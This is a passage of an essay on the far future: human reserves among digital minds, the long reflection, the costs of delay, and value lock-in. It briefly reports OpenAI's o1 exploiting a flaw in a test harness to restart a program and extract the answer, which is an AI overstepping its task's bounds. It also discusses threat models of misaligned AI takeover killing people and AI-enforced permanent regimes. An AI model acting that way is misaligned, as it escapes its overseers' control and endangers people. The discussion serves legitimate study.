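Teaching ethics changes people's values, and Baum thinks it generally should, so designers need a standard for telling good influence from bad. They can't get it from society's combined values, because people could have manipulated those too. He suggests that designers might instead give the AI an ethical framework that doesn't depend on adding up people's views. That could mean going back to a directly stated goal, which would bring back all the questions about copies and tiny minds.

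It could also mean telling the AI to do what is morally right. Moral truths, if there are any, presumably don't change when one country kills another's voters. But people would find the AI's answer very hard to check. If it reported that morality required hedonium everywhere, they might not be able to tell whether it had discovered a moral truth or misunderstood the word "right".

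## Whether a human share would last

A human reserve protects people only for as long as the optimisers leave it alone. Humans might own the computers and write the laws when the bargain is made, but a few decades later they could be a tiny minority among minds that think faster and would get more out of the same resources. Shulman and Bostrom point out that widely accepted principles might then be enough to make humans lose their share. If digital minds had equal welfare payments, equal votes and the freedom to reproduce, this could happen without a war.

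### An equal income for a population that doubles every month

Suppose that Shulman and Bostrom's tax-funded basic income starts at $1,000 a month for each of eight billion humans, or $8 trillion in total. One million digital minds then qualify for the same payment. Their number doubles every month, while the total stays at $8 trillion. After *n* months, the payment in dollars is

8 × 10¹² / (8 × 10⁹ + 10⁶ × 2ⁿ)

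| Months | Digital minds | Their share of the votes | Monthly payment to each human and digital mind |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 million | 0.01% | $1,000 |
| 10 | 1 billion | 11% | $887 |
| 13 | 8.2 billion | 51% | $494 |
| 17 | 131 billion | 94% | $58 |
| 20 | 1 trillion | 99% | $7.57 |
| 23 | 8.4 trillion | 99.9% | $0.95 |

Digital minds have a majority by month 13 and could vote to change the payment, the tax or the law of property. If a human needs $100 a month to survive, the payment is too small for humans by month 17 but would still be enough for digital minds. In Shulman and Bostrom's example, the same energy supports 120 times as much digital life as human life, so a digital mind could live on about 83 cents a month.

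Even economic growth that doubled the budget every year would delay the human shortfall by less than two months. Starting with a thousand digital minds instead of a million would delay it by ten months. In practice, digital minds could multiply only as fast as factories built computers, so these dates are only illustrative. But the payments would help to fund the population growth that exhausted the budget, since $1,000 a month could support about 1,200 digital minds.

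Humans might have no income apart from their share. Shulman and Bostrom expect that mass-produced digital workers could push wages down towards the cost of running a machine, which may be less than a person needs for food. Digital minds could also have a claim to help that most humans lack, because their owners might delete them whenever a newer version earned more on the same hardware. Many would then die very young although they could have lived for centuries. A government that gave priority to people facing an early death would have to help these minds before most humans.

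### Rules that humans might accept for themselves

Humans could insist on special treatment. Some contractarian theories, which base justice on the bargain that the parties would strike, might give humans a large share while they were powerful but little once they were weak. Communities might also have a right to favour their own members, as states do when they spend more on their citizens than on poorer foreigners. However, a digital mind that had worked for years as someone's assistant would arguably belong to the community more than a human stranger on another continent.

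Shulman and Bostrom suggest asking whether we would accept the same arrangement among beings who weren't digital. They use two principles from earlier work by Bostrom and Yudkowsky about beings with the same functionality and the same conscious experience. Under *substrate non-discrimination*, two such beings have the same moral status even if one runs on neurons and the other on silicon. Under *ontogeny non-discrimination*, the same is true even if they came into existence in different ways, for example one by birth and the other by copying.

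Neither principle requires everyone to own the same amount. Two people can have equal moral status even if only one of them inherited a farm. So humans could keep a reserve as property, or because somebody had promised it to them, but they couldn't justify it by claiming that biological minds matter more than digital ones. Reserving it for biological humans alone would also be awkward. If a resident made a digital copy of herself with the same abilities and experiences, whoever controlled entry would need a reason to admit one of them and exclude the other.

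Limits on reproduction may be easier to justify. Shulman and Bostrom imagine that people could make a baby every few minutes by pouring garden debris into a reactor. Societies would probably restrict this, since a few parents could have enough children to bankrupt any welfare system. Parents might have to post a bond large enough to support each child, or apply for a permit under a quota. If people could make exact duplicates of themselves, constitutions would presumably stop the richest candidates from winning elections by copying their supporters. For example, each original could share a single vote with all their copies. If we would accept such rules for ourselves, it may be acceptable to apply them to digital minds.

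In the example above, a digital mind costs about $10 a year to run, so at 5% interest a $200 bond would support it indefinitely. Such bonds would protect the welfare budget but not the human majority, since any mind that earned more than it needed could buy bonds for its copies.

Making copies share their original's vote would protect the human majority, perhaps too well. The original million digital minds would have a million votes, and after 23 months the whole population of eight trillion would still have only a million. That seems reasonable if somebody made most of the copies last week to win an election, but much less so for a copy who has lived for a century, has her own work and friends, and still holds about an eight-millionth of a vote. Human children don't share their parents' votes. A rule that limited how fast any family's votes could grow would treat humans and digital minds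 alike, but if both grew at the limit, it would preserve whatever balance of power existed when it began.

### Building neighbours who agree

Humans may eventually be too weak to enforce any of these rules. Shulman and Bostrom therefore suggest creating a supermajority of digital minds who have very good lives and want to uphold the arrangement, and designing later generations to want the same. The outcome needn't be sinister, since many people already think it right to protect minorities who are expensive to support. Shulman and Bostrom's examples include the elderly, white rhinos and the British Royal Family.

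Engineering digital minds to accept existing property rights is more troubling than the outcome it would secure. Few people object when parents teach their children to respect existing institutions. Many more would object if parents edited an embryo's genes so that the child would never question who owned what, because the edit would be made before there was anyone to argue with it. If digital minds have the same moral status as children, people should worry about engineering their consent too.

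Shulman and Bostrom offer two replies. Human reproduction has a natural default that parents can leave alone, but programmers building a mind may have no such default. They have to give it some preferences, so they might as well choose ones with good consequences. Digital minds might also avoid the inner conflict that people would fear for an engineered child, who could feel terribly guilty about disappointing her parents or have to suppress other desires. A programmer might add respect for humans with a "light touch" that didn't interfere with the mind's other desires.

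The reply about defaults shows that programmers must choose, but not that they may choose whatever suits them. Parents have to pick a school, but they shouldn't pick one that trains the child to be their servant. The reply about inner conflict could also be used to justify creating perfectly happy slaves, provided that their makers had removed every wish for freedom.

The proposal is easier to defend because it might require little of digital minds. If humans kept only 0.01% of resources, digital minds could do as they liked with the other 99.99%. Respecting that division would be more like not stealing than like servitude. The proposal would be harder to defend if digital minds couldn't reconsider after learning, say, that people in the reserve were torturing other minds for fun, but allowing them to reconsider would make the reserve less secure.

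The disposition might also fade. Suppose that one mind in a million loses it, and that its descendants multiply 0.01% faster in each generation because they use the human share too. They would be as numerous as everyone else after about 138,000 generations, or 11,500 years at one generation a month. This advantage is small, but a reserve may have to last for billions of years. The majority would therefore have to find and stop defectors as well as leave humans alone themselves.

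### What may cross the border

An optimiser that pursued its goal to the limit would need more precise instructions than Baum and Owe give about what it is allowed to do to the other side of the boundary.

No machine could obey the simplest rule, which is to have no effect on the reserve at all, because everything with mass pulls on everything else and light from the nearest optimised star would reach Earth within a few years. The rule therefore has to limit the effect instead. If the limit applied to each machine separately, a million machines could each block a millionth of the sunlight and leave Earth in the dark. If it applied to the total, the optimisers would have to agree on how to divide it.

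Sunlight and gravity are the easiest effects to specify, because physicists can calculate them. The optimisers would have to leave a gap in their solar collectors for Earth, and they couldn't use much of the Sun as raw material. Removing half its mass slowly would double the size of Earth's orbit, and removing it suddenly would let Earth escape. Giving up the Sun would be a real sacrifice early on because, as *On Eating the Sun* points out, it contains the vast majority of the mass within four light years. A commenter on the piece expects that a society with even vaguely democratic institutions would probably keep the Sun, since most people would want to keep living on Earth in their own bodies.

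Information is harder to control. An optimiser that couldn't touch the reserve might still persuade the residents to sell it, and it would presumably be very persuasive. A ban on all signals would prevent this, but because an optimiser could hide a message in the light of a star, the ban would have to cover starlight too, which would end most astronomy.

Some residents may want to leave the reserve, and some optimised minds may want to enter it. If newcomers could copy themselves and vote, the problem of the doubling population would recur inside the reserve. Limits on copying would have to apply to existing residents too, because an uploaded human could multiply as fast as any immigrant.

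The reserve might also threaten the optimisers. In *But why would the AI kill us?*, the AI safety researcher Nate Soares argues that people who have built one superintelligent AI could build another, and that the first might find it easier to kill them than to guard against a rival. A commenter replies that assigning several superintelligent AI police to each human would use little energy compared with the human's own body. But a reserve policed in this way would hardly be independent, and an optimiser allowed to enter in self-defence would decide for itself what counted as a threat.

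Danger could also come from elsewhere. An optimiser with strict orders to leave Earth alone would have to let an asteroid hit it. If the orders allowed rescue, they would have to distinguish an asteroid from, say, a war between two countries or a foolish election result.

### Whether an AI with other values would leave a share

Border rules are useful only if the optimisers have some reason to obey them. People might fail to give a powerful AI the values they intended, and it might then have no interest in any agreement with humans. Some people hope that it would leave humans a share anyway because it would lose so little by doing so.

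Leaving humans a share could certainly take few resources. Yudkowsky's *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight* gives the fraction of the Sun's light that falls on Earth as about 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰. Leaving Earth its sunlight would delay Armstrong and Sandberg's six-hour launch by about ten microseconds.

Yudkowsky replies that an AI wouldn't spare Earth merely because doing so would take few of its resources. Bernard Arnault had $170 billion, but he wouldn't give a stranger $77 merely because he could afford it, though that is the same fraction of his wealth as Earth's share of the Sun's light. The AI would have to want something that lived on Earth. If it did, the size of the Solar System would hardly matter, because people need so little energy. Human bodies run on about 100 watts each, so 800 gigawatts, roughly five millionths of the sunlight that reaches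 Earth, could keep everyone alive.

Humans probably couldn't buy the sunlight either. Economists have shown that two countries can both gain from trade even if one is better at producing everything. Yudkowsky objects that this compares trading with working alone, and leaves out the option of taking the other country's land. Cars made most working horses unnecessary, and it wasn't always profitable to keep feeding them. Soares observes that most of the remaining horses are there because people like horses.

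An AI that wanted only a little energy might still leave humans alone. Yudkowsky doubts that every AI would want so little, because companies would replace an unambitious AI with a more profitable one. A lazy AI might also build a hard-working successor to save itself effort. He also describes a security test in which OpenAI's o1 model had to break into a program that had failed to start. The model found a flaw in the testing system, started a new copy of the program and made it reveal the answer. The episode shows persistence at an assigned task, which is weak evidence that a future AI would want the whole Sun.

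Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher, agrees that an AI with no interest in humans might kill them, but he thinks some slight interest is quite likely. In the comments on Soares's post, he guesses that an AI would gain only a billionth to a trillionth more resources by killing everyone. Sparing people would set the AI back mainly by slowing its development to keep Earth habitable, and he expects a delay of about a month. With so little to gain or lose, even a tiny preference for or against human survival could decide whether the AI kills people.

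A trillionth of humanity's yearly income is about $100. Christiano notes that people would spend far more than this on many things, including respect for gods they don't believe in. An AI's preferences might be just as varied, and could easily include some regard for the civilisation that created it. If it gave humans a trillionth of the 10²² stars within reach, they would have ten billion.

Whether an AI that cared a little about humans would spare them depends a lot on what form that care took. It might set aside a small budget for humans, much as people do for charity, and a trillionth of its resources would then be plenty. But it might add up everything it values and count human survival as worth a trillionth of the total. It would then kill everyone if sparing them meant giving up a billionth. People are often generous with small sums because the money would make little difference to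 their own lives. An AI whose main goal was linear in resources wouldn't have that reason.

Soares doubts that slight kindness would take a form humans could accept. People who decided to preserve nature might also redesign it so that wild animals no longer suffered. An AI that liked humans might make similar improvements and end up with a facsimile of humanity. He has also asked whether an AI that set out to satisfy a baby's preferences would let the baby grow up. Christiano answers that ordinary helpers try something else when the people they are helping strongly object. That seems a good reason to think that a slightly kind AI wouldn't kill people against their will, but a weaker reason to think that it wouldn't change their culture so gradually that they never objected to any one step.

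### Danger in the early years

Christiano puts the chance that an AI takeover would kill billions of people at about 50%, and thinks the most likely cause would be conflict between AIs. Growing a few days faster would add almost nothing to the total resources the AIs could eventually have, but it might let one AI take a much larger share. Each would then have a strong reason to use Earth's resources immediately. Soares expects less of this conflict because he thinks a single AI could win quickly.

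Christiano gives other possible causes. A fairly weak AI might threaten people or kill them because it had no safer way to stop them fighting back. Another AI might want to turn Earth in particular into a data centre, or might be too impatient to accept any delay.

A human reserve that takes up almost none of an AI's resources in the long run could take up a large share of them at the beginning. The Solar System is one part in 10²² of the accessible universe, but it is all that a new AI has until its probes reach another star.

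Ryan Greenblatt predicts in Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* that a takeover by misaligned AIs would kill a large fraction of people but probably not everyone. In *John Clark Levin's Shortform*, Levin expects either relatively few deaths or complete extinction. He argues that people would fight back, so they are unlikely to die merely as a side effect of rapid industrial growth. These forecasts are speculative.

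### What humans would lose even in comfort

*Sanctuary for Humans* proposes promising everyone alive today a permanent refuge, either Earth or the Solar System, before people decide what to do with the rest of the universe. People could then consider strange futures on their merits, without fearing that they would be killed if they accepted the best argument. This would work only if they believed the refuge would last. A commenter on the proposal adds that survival is only one kind of success, because humans could live in safety and still lose control of the future.

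*Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* describes a likely result of current AI development in which humans live as well as their small share of resources allows but never regain control of the rest. The essay argues that they might escape the fate of farmed animals, which suffer because people profit from using them. A very advanced AI would have no use for humans, and so no reason of that kind to mistreat them. It would need only as much goodwill as people might feel towards a civilisation of intelligent octopuses that was safe to preserve and took few resources. It might acquire this goodwill from training on human writing.

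Several commenters find this too hopeful. One thinks the balance is fragile, because an AI might let humans die out if it valued them slightly less, or share power with them if it valued them slightly more. Another cites humanity's treatment of indigenous peoples and asks why an AI trained on human writing would behave better. The essay's idea of survival is also rather weak, since its author accepts in reply to a comment that a very stingy AI might let everyone die and later recreate humanity from genetic data and internet archives. That would preserve something of humanity but would not help anyone now alive.

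Even with a kind and reliable AI, resources would still be limited. A given amount of matter can support only so much computation, so people who wanted to become as capable as the strongest AIs could not. In the very distant future, when energy runs short everywhere, a civilisation with a small store would have to shrink or end sooner than one with a large store. On the logarithmic scale used earlier, a single star would still give people 45% of the value of owning all 10²² stars, but that figure counts only resources and leaves out the value of having a say in what happens to the other stars.

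People disagree about how much this would matter. One commenter on Soares's post says that most people care much more about whether they and their families will be killed than about who controls the galaxies. Soares suspects that many of them would change their minds if they thought about it longer.

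## Deciding later: the case for long deliberation and its price

Every proposal so far commits the galaxies to some use, or to owners who will choose one, while people still disagree about what matters. Ord instead proposes waiting. *What is existential security?* summarises the three-phase strategy for humanity that he sets out in his book *The Precipice* (2020). People first reach existential security, where the risk of losing humanity's long-term potential is low and stays low. Once past the danger, Ord writes in a passage quoted at the start of *For A Deep Reflection*, humanity would have "room to breathe". People then begin the *long reflection*, in which they work out what they would most like to do with humanity's potential. They try to achieve it only afterwards.

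Nobody has settled how long the long reflection would take. *‘Long reflection’ is crazy bad idea* (Hanson, 2021) collects suggestions from Ord's "centuries (or more)" through tens of thousands of years to the million years that MacAskill once mentioned. *Quotes about the long reflection* (MichaelA, 2020) reproduces the Global Priorities Institute's version, in which civilisation dedicates itself to finding out what is ultimately of value, perhaps with improved minds, before it makes any decision as hard to undo as spreading to the stars.

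Ord doesn't expect everyone to become a philosopher. He thinks people would go on pursuing knowledge, prosperity and justice, and that many would take only a passing interest in the reflection. But they would have to hold off from bold and irreversible projects until they were confident about the broad aim. That would presumably allow a new vaccine but rule out sending a fleet of probes to every galaxy. A city on Mars is harder to classify, because people could close it in principle, but the million residents who grew up there might object.

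A wide ban could also defeat its own purpose. *The Long Reflection as the Great Stagnation* warns that limits on physical progress might damage people's rationality and capacity for moral progress, both of which they need to choose well. In *What We Owe the Future*, MacAskill himself thinks a full long reflection is unlikely and treats it as an ideal to approximate.

### Whether safety can come first

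The order of the phases is open to question. According to the forum entry *Long reflection*, critics argue that people could hardly remove nearly all existential risk without making large, irreversible decisions about global government, space settlement and the enhancement of human minds, which the reflection was supposed to make.

*Beyond Existential Risk* (2026) gives an example. Small terrorist groups have weapons that could kill everyone, and governments must decide whether to form a strong world government. If they do, the risk of extinction this century falls from 1% to zero. But the new government also locks in more authoritarian control and less diversity, which makes the future 5% less valuable for as long as it lasts. If an unharmed future is worth 1, the expected values are

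without the world government: 0.99 × 1 = 0.99

with the world government: 1 × 0.95 = 0.95

People should therefore accept the 1% risk. Forming the government would be worthwhile only if it lowered the risk by more than five percentage points. In reality, nobody could measure the 5% loss in advance, so people might become safe without knowing what they had given up.

There are less demanding ways to keep decisions open. *Beyond Existential Risk* suggests treaties that lapse unless governments renew them, and an explicit temporary ban on settling or acquiring resources in space. Such a ban would be a modest version of the long reflection, limited to space and leaving most of life on Earth unaffected.

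### A nanny or a waystation

In 2012, the AI researcher Ben Goertzel suggested an "AI nanny". As Baum and Owe describe it, an AI would guide the deliberation, whereas humans would lead it in the long reflection.

A nanny might at least be able to enforce the wait. Armstrong and Sandberg's launch needs only six hours of the Sun's output, so a single group with enough solar collectors could break a pause. Few human institutions have lasted 1,000 years, let alone 10,000. A nanny would also need a less exact goal than an optimiser, because it could prevent launches without knowing what pleasure is or whether copies count. It would still have to recognise which actions are irreversible and when people had finished thinking. It would then have to give up its power, and an AI strong enough to stop all other launches could presumably refuse.

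MacAskill now prefers a more general idea, which he calls *viatopia* in *What sort of post-superintelligence society should we aim for?* (2026). Viatopia is a state of society that is on track for a near-best future, whatever that future turns out to be. He compares it to high ground, which lost travellers can sensibly climb to look around even if they don't know where they should be going.

MacAskill also gives a more exact definition. A society is a viatopia if its expected value is at least half that of a guaranteed best feasible outcome, meaning one better than 99.99% of the ways things could go, judged from today. He estimates that the expected value of the future, if humanity survives, is 5% to 10% of what it might be, so today's prospects would have to improve at least fivefold to meet this standard.

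His provisional list begins with conditions useful for almost any aim, such as material abundance, scientific knowledge, gains from trade, the ability to avoid war and a very low risk of catastrophe. He adds three conditions for steering well: a wide variety of futures stays possible, people are able and willing to reflect on their values, and better arguments win over time.

The long reflection is one candidate for viatopia, but MacAskill doesn't want to define viatopia as a long period. Superintelligent AI might help people do centuries' worth of thinking in a short time. He also mentions arrangements with less central debate, such as Robert Nozick's "meta-utopia", where communities live by different ideals and anyone may move from one to another.

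A commenter asks why people who have always been bad at describing utopia should be any better at describing viatopia. Part of the answer is that some conditions, such as avoiding nuclear war, are easy to judge because nearly every plan depends on them. Others are harder to judge, and they can conflict. For example, MacAskill wants a viatopia's institutions to be stable enough that nobody can easily overturn them, but that stability is itself a form of lock-in.

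Another commenter proposes relying on markets, with taxes to correct their failures. Ord replies that even a perfect market guarantees only that nobody could gain without somebody else losing. Such a market could still leave billions of people in poverty unless a large redistribution came first, and the same would be true of a market in galaxies.

### When waiting pays

The argument for waiting rests on *option value*, the benefit of keeping a choice open. People who deliberate first may learn something important that lets them avoid a mistake that would affect the whole universe. If they learn nothing, they can still do what they would have done at the start, and the only loss is from the delay.

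Suppose that people who choose now can expect to achieve a fraction *A* of the possible value. After deliberating they would achieve *B* if time cost nothing, but the delay destroys a share *c*. Waiting pays when

*B*(1 − *c*) > *A*, or equivalently (*B* − *A*)/*B* > *c*

We can estimate *c* from the expansion of the universe. According to Ord, light sent now can reach galaxies up to 16.5 billion light years away, but this limit shrinks by about one light year a year, which puts about three more galaxies out of reach each year. Because volume depends on the cube of the radius, the share of volume lost each year is three times the share of radius lost, or one part in 5.5 billion. The share is the same for slower probes that travel at a constant speed.

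Over 10,000 years, the loss comes to about two parts in a million. If people expected to achieve 10% of the possible value by choosing now, they would need to achieve only 10.00002% by choosing later to make up for that loss.

This counts only the galaxies that move out of reach. Stars in the galaxies still within reach also burn fuel during the delay, and nobody uses the energy. In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom estimates that every second of delay in colonising the Virgo Supercluster, the collection of galaxies around our own, loses about 10²⁹ potential human lives if they run on computers, and over 10¹³ if they are biological.

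Bostrom calculates that a utilitarian should accept a delay of over 10 million years to reduce existential risk by a single percentage point. Galaxies last for billions of years, so even a long delay loses only a small part of the total value.

His comparison implies that a year's delay loses at most about a billionth of everything, around five times the loss from expansion alone. At that rate, a delay of 10,000 years loses up to 0.001%. A one-in-a-thousand chance of discovering a mistake that would have wasted 1% of the universe is enough to offset that loss. This holds even when counting absolute losses, as Häggström does, because a better choice also improves all the remaining galaxies.

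The calculation assumes that value matters equally whenever it occurs. Someone who discounted the future by just 0.01% a year would value the universe only 37% as much after 10,000 years, so the choice would have to be nearly three times as good to make up for the delay. The calculation also assumes that deliberation makes the choice better on average.

Risk is a bigger drawback of waiting than either lost galaxies or wasted starlight. The literature on AI timing distinguishes *transition risk*, which people face once when they take a dangerous step, from *state risk*, which builds up while they stay in the same situation. The table compares state risk with the other drawbacks.

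| Length of deliberation | Share of galaxies lost (from Ord) | Total cost of delay, at most (from Bostrom) | Chance of catastrophe at 1 in a million a year | Chance of catastrophe at 1 in 10,000 a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 years | 0.000002% | 0.00001% | 0.01% | 1% |
| 10,000 years | 0.0002% | 0.001% | 1% | 63% |
| 1 million years | 0.02% | 0.1% | 63% | almost 100% |

If 10,000 years of thought would double the value of the outcome, the delay is worthwhile only if the yearly risk of catastrophe is below about one in 14,000. If it would improve the outcome by 1%, the risk has to be below one in a million. This is a good reason for Ord to put safety first, even though it is hard to reach safety without making irreversible choices.

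Only the risk added by waiting should count against waiting, since some dangers would remain after people had acted. But for many dangers, most of the risk would come from waiting. A war or an engineered disease could kill everyone while they all lived around one star, but would be much less likely to do so once they lived around millions.

### Claiming galaxies before deciding how to use them

People could perhaps avoid part of the loss from waiting by launching the probes first and deliberating afterwards. A probe already has to carry designs for factories, rockets and copies of itself, so an order to build only a base and wait for a message from Earth would add almost nothing to its load. If the order slowed the probe by one part in a trillion, after ten billion light years it would be a hundredth of a light year behind a probe without the order. Settlers who cared only about speed would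 therefore have hardly any advantage over settlers who meant to use the galaxies well. Machines can also compare their copies of the order and correct errors, so it need not drift the way genes do.

The answer could arrive very late. Probes that held 99% of light speed would reach 99% as far as light can, stopping 165 million light years short of light's limit. The furthest distance that a message from Earth can reach shrinks by no more than about one light year a year. People on Earth could therefore deliberate for at least 165 million years and still get their instructions to the furthest of these probes. For probes at half of light speed, they would have at least eight billion years.

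Hearing back from the machines is harder. Ord calculates that nothing leaving today could travel more than half the reachable distance and still get a signal home. For at least seven eighths of the reachable galaxies, people on Earth would never learn whether the machines had obeyed, so they would have to deliberate at home and get the answer right without feedback.

Without rivals, an early launch gains very little. In 10,000 years, the expansion of the universe would put only two parts in a million of the reachable galaxies out of reach. Launching early matters more if somebody else might take the galaxies first, or if the deliberation is extremely long, since a billion years would put up to 17% of them out of reach.

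A head start isn't enough to keep rivals out. If the caretaker probes left now at half the speed of light and a defector launched 10,000 years later at 99%, the defector would overtake them about 10,000 light years from Earth, still inside the Milky Way. To hold distant galaxies, the caretakers would need to travel nearly as fast as anyone ever could.

Launching the probes also decides some things that the deliberation was meant to leave open. Armstrong and Sandberg's plan uses up Mercury, and planets or asteroids in every galaxy the probes reach, so someone who shares Rolston's respect for untouched worlds would regard much of the damage as already done. The waiting machines would also tempt people to take control of them, since anyone who seized the transmitter on Earth and whatever codes the probes accepted could command billions of galaxies with a single message. A ban on settlement doesn't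 create that temptation, although it is useless against a group that breaks it. The caretaker plan seems better than a ban only if people trust one another more to share a transmitter than to refrain from launching.

### People who cannot wait

None of this includes the people who would die in the meantime. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, points out that disease, ageing and other misfortunes kill 170,000 people a day. At that rate, about 620 billion people would die in 10,000 years. He compares building superintelligence to a risky operation on a patient with an otherwise fatal illness.

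His simplest model gives people an average of 40 more years without superintelligence. With it, medicine keeps everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old, and they can expect about 1,400 years. If *x* is the chance that superintelligence kills everyone at once, launching it immediately lengthens the average remaining life when

(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

which holds for any risk below about 97%. The cut-off depends heavily on the 1,400 years. If superintelligence added only 20 years, it would fall to one third.

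People can also wait for safety research to lower the risk. In this model roughly one person in 40 dies each year, so with a 20% chance of disaster, another year's research is worthwhile only if it lowers that chance by about two percentage points. For people now alive, a reduction of one percentage point therefore justifies about six months' delay, compared with more than 10 million years in *Astronomical Waste*. The difference comes from whose lives count. Someone who cares about all possible future people can accept a long delay, but hardly anyone alive today would live through even a century of reflection.

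Bostrom then adds discounting, better quality of life, diminishing returns to longer life and safety tests to his model. In many of his settings, the best delay is a few years at most. Often the best plan is to develop the technology quickly and then pause for months or a few years before using it widely, because researchers can learn most when they have the actual system to study. He calls this "swift to harbor, slow to berth". The old and the sick also have more reason to hurry than the young and comfortable.

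A cure for ageing that didn't depend on full superintelligence would change the result. Death rates would already be very low, so people who discounted the future only slightly might accept a long wait for safer AI.

Bostrom left for later work the question of what timing would be best from the standpoint of all possible future people. In the online discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he says he wouldn't argue that the view he modelled is correct, but that it might deserve a voice in a moral parliament. A critic there worried that people would quote the paper as a case for acceleration anyway. Häggström, in *Full speed ahead*, reads the paper as mostly favouring rushing ahead, a position he finds abhorrent in present circumstances. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* had earlier suggested that humanity could rationally accept a risk of a few percent, and that selfish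 actors who valued their own survival should accept even more.

These models are about delaying superintelligence, whereas the long reflection would delay the use of the galaxies. People could delay the second without delaying the first. A safe AI could help to cure diseases within a few years, and perhaps end much animal suffering too, while people left the stars alone for another 10,000 years. That would require an AI that would do limited jobs, or act as a nanny, before anyone had told it what to do with the universe. If people can make a superintelligence safe only by first giving it the right final goal, they have to reflect before they build it, and everyone who dies in the meantime misses its benefits.

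## Whether deliberation could stay open and reach an answer

A long deliberation is worth the wait only if nobody settles the matter in the meantime and the deliberation eventually produces an answer, and there are good reasons to doubt both.

### How the choice could close early

No regime has lasted for ever. Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" fell after twelve years, and the Aztec empire after about a century. Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, explains why a future regime might not fall. Regimes have fallen because foreigners invaded, leaders died, new technology favoured new values, or soldiers and citizens rebelled. A world government would have no foreigners to fear. Artificial general intelligence (AGI), here meaning AI that can do any task at least as well and as cheaply as a person, could remove most of the other causes. Machines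 don't age, and a government with loyal machines doesn't depend on soldiers who might change sides.

In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), MacAskill describes how a dominant government could make a constitution permanent.

1. Train an AI to understand the constitution, and give it the goal of enforcing it.
2. Put that AI in charge of the police and the army, or build every military robot to obey the constitution.
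3. Store copies of the AI in many places, so that no single accident can destroy them all.
4. Restart the original from time to time, to check that the working versions still have the same goal.

Copying errors are comparatively easy to correct by storing several copies and going with the majority. If each copy has an independent 1% chance of having a particular digit wrong, the majority of three copies will be wrong about 0.03% of the time, and the majority of eleven about once in two billion.

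Stopping the goal itself from changing is harder. An AI that governs for millions of years has to keep learning, and what it learns might alter what it values. Finnveden and colleagues suggest consulting many copies with different experiences and following the majority. A very cautious government could forbid any reasoning that might change its values, which would end moral philosophy. Leaving aliens aside, Finnveden and colleagues think it more likely than not that a society could stay stable for a trillion years, though they can't rule out every source of drift. They also assume that people will learn how to give AI the goals they intend. If people build powerful AI without learning this, AIs with other goals may take control, which wouldn't keep the choice open either.

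The case for lock-in was once much less developed. *Weak point in most important century lock in* revisits its author's own series of essays on why this century could be the most important in history. It calls lock-in one of the series' weakest points and describes the original treatment as "pretty hand-wavy".

Values could also last without anyone enforcing them. MacAskill imagines Stalin uploading his mind and filling the Politburo, the police and the army with copies of himself. Immortality alone might not have helped past dictators much. Finnveden and colleagues cite an analysis by Anders Sandberg in which the average dictator would have ruled only four years longer without ageing. But people could also choose the values of the next generation, and citizens designed to love their government would need no surveillance. Some people might edit their own minds, for instance to make their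 faith unshakeable, and others might feel pressure to do the same to prove their loyalty. Millions of such voluntary decisions could end the deliberation without anyone intending it.

A race to settle space could have a similar effect. If star systems are much easier to defend than to attack, whoever gets there first can keep them, and the original distribution will shape what happens afterwards, even if some owners trade. MacAskill thinks this is plausible, although there have been no such conflicts to test it against.

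Lock-in could start with a short period of secure power. MacAskill describes rulers who secure their power for 10 years, use that time to secure another 20, then another 40, and so on. After 17 such periods they would have ruled for more than a million years. To be likely to last that long, they must become steadily more secure. If they had a 90% chance of keeping power in each period, they would have only a 17% chance of keeping it through all 17. If their risk of losing power started at 10% and halved each period, they would have an 81% chance. MacAskill expects rulers to become more secure because AI would help them avoid mistakes and prevent rebellions.

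Finnveden and colleagues point out that, even without such rulers, a society with a fixed chance each year of entering some lasting state will eventually enter one. If that chance were one in a thousand, the choice would have a 37% chance of still being open after 1,000 years and about a one in 22,000 chance after 10,000 years.

MacAskill guesses that events this century will reduce the variance in the future's value (how widely the possible outcomes differ) by about a third, leaving about two thirds. He expects most of that reduction to come from something other than extinction or an AI takeover. In *Is there anything we can do to make the longterm future go better*, he also puts the chance that an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly speeds up its own development, will begin within ten years at over one in three.

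### Who would stop everyone else

Preventing all this requires the power to stop other people, which Hanson considers the greater danger. *Robin Hanson on the Long Reflection*, a 2021 forum discussion, reproduces the core of his argument. Many people make similar small choices, and within a few decades these add up to changes that would be extremely hard to reverse. Preventing such changes for centuries would require much stronger and more intrusive coordination than preventing a nuclear war or a pandemic. Hanson says this coordination would deserve the name "world government".

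He also expects that during the wait people would get used to a static society devoted to discussing values, and that many would come to think it ideal. If ending the wait required a strong consensus, a small group could prolong it, perhaps for ever.

Stocker's *Reflecting on the Long Reflection* uses nuclear war to illustrate the earlier worry that people may have to make irreversible decisions just to become safe. Removing the risk of nuclear war might require a global government or a single power with a monopoly on nuclear weapons.

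One commenter in the forum discussion replies that people need to block only changes that are irreversible in principle. Hanson answers that this depends on how much people are willing to pay, because if no price is too high, nothing short of extinction may be irreversible. This objection is fair for changes to a city or a legal system, but less convincing for galaxies, because nobody could call back, at any price, a probe that had left at 99% of light speed and ignored its messages.

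Ord replied in the discussion under *The Long (Self-)Correction*, a 2026 post by the researcher Wei Dai. He says that Hanson is attacking a straw man, because neither Ord nor MacAskill has proposed banning all new technology. They would delay only radical steps such as building superintelligence or spreading through the galaxy. Ord would also continue the untidy process of the last three thousand years, in which he says people have improved their moral views through philosophy, politics, religion and civil society, rather than have a formal institution run the reflection.

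This version needs much less policing but offers less protection. If people forbid only a few technologies, ordinary changes could still entrench a set of values long before the reflection ends. If they forbid more, they come closer to the static society that worries Hanson.

How hard a ban would be to enforce also depends on who wants what it forbids. A commenter in the 2021 discussion thinks people would never accept a ban on extending life beyond 120 years while philosophers debated whether an ageless society was desirable. The commenter thinks people could delay a technology that was very expensive and offered individuals no clear benefit. Sending probes to distant galaxies fits that description fairly well, since nobody now alive would see most of the results. Superintelligence doesn't fit it, because it might cure its builders' diseases and make them rich.

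Some participants accept that a long reflection would be unpleasant but consider the alternatives worse, including the world of Hanson's book *The Age of Em*, in which competing copies of human minds run the economy. Hanson would prefer even an unconstrained version of that world to an eternal reflection.

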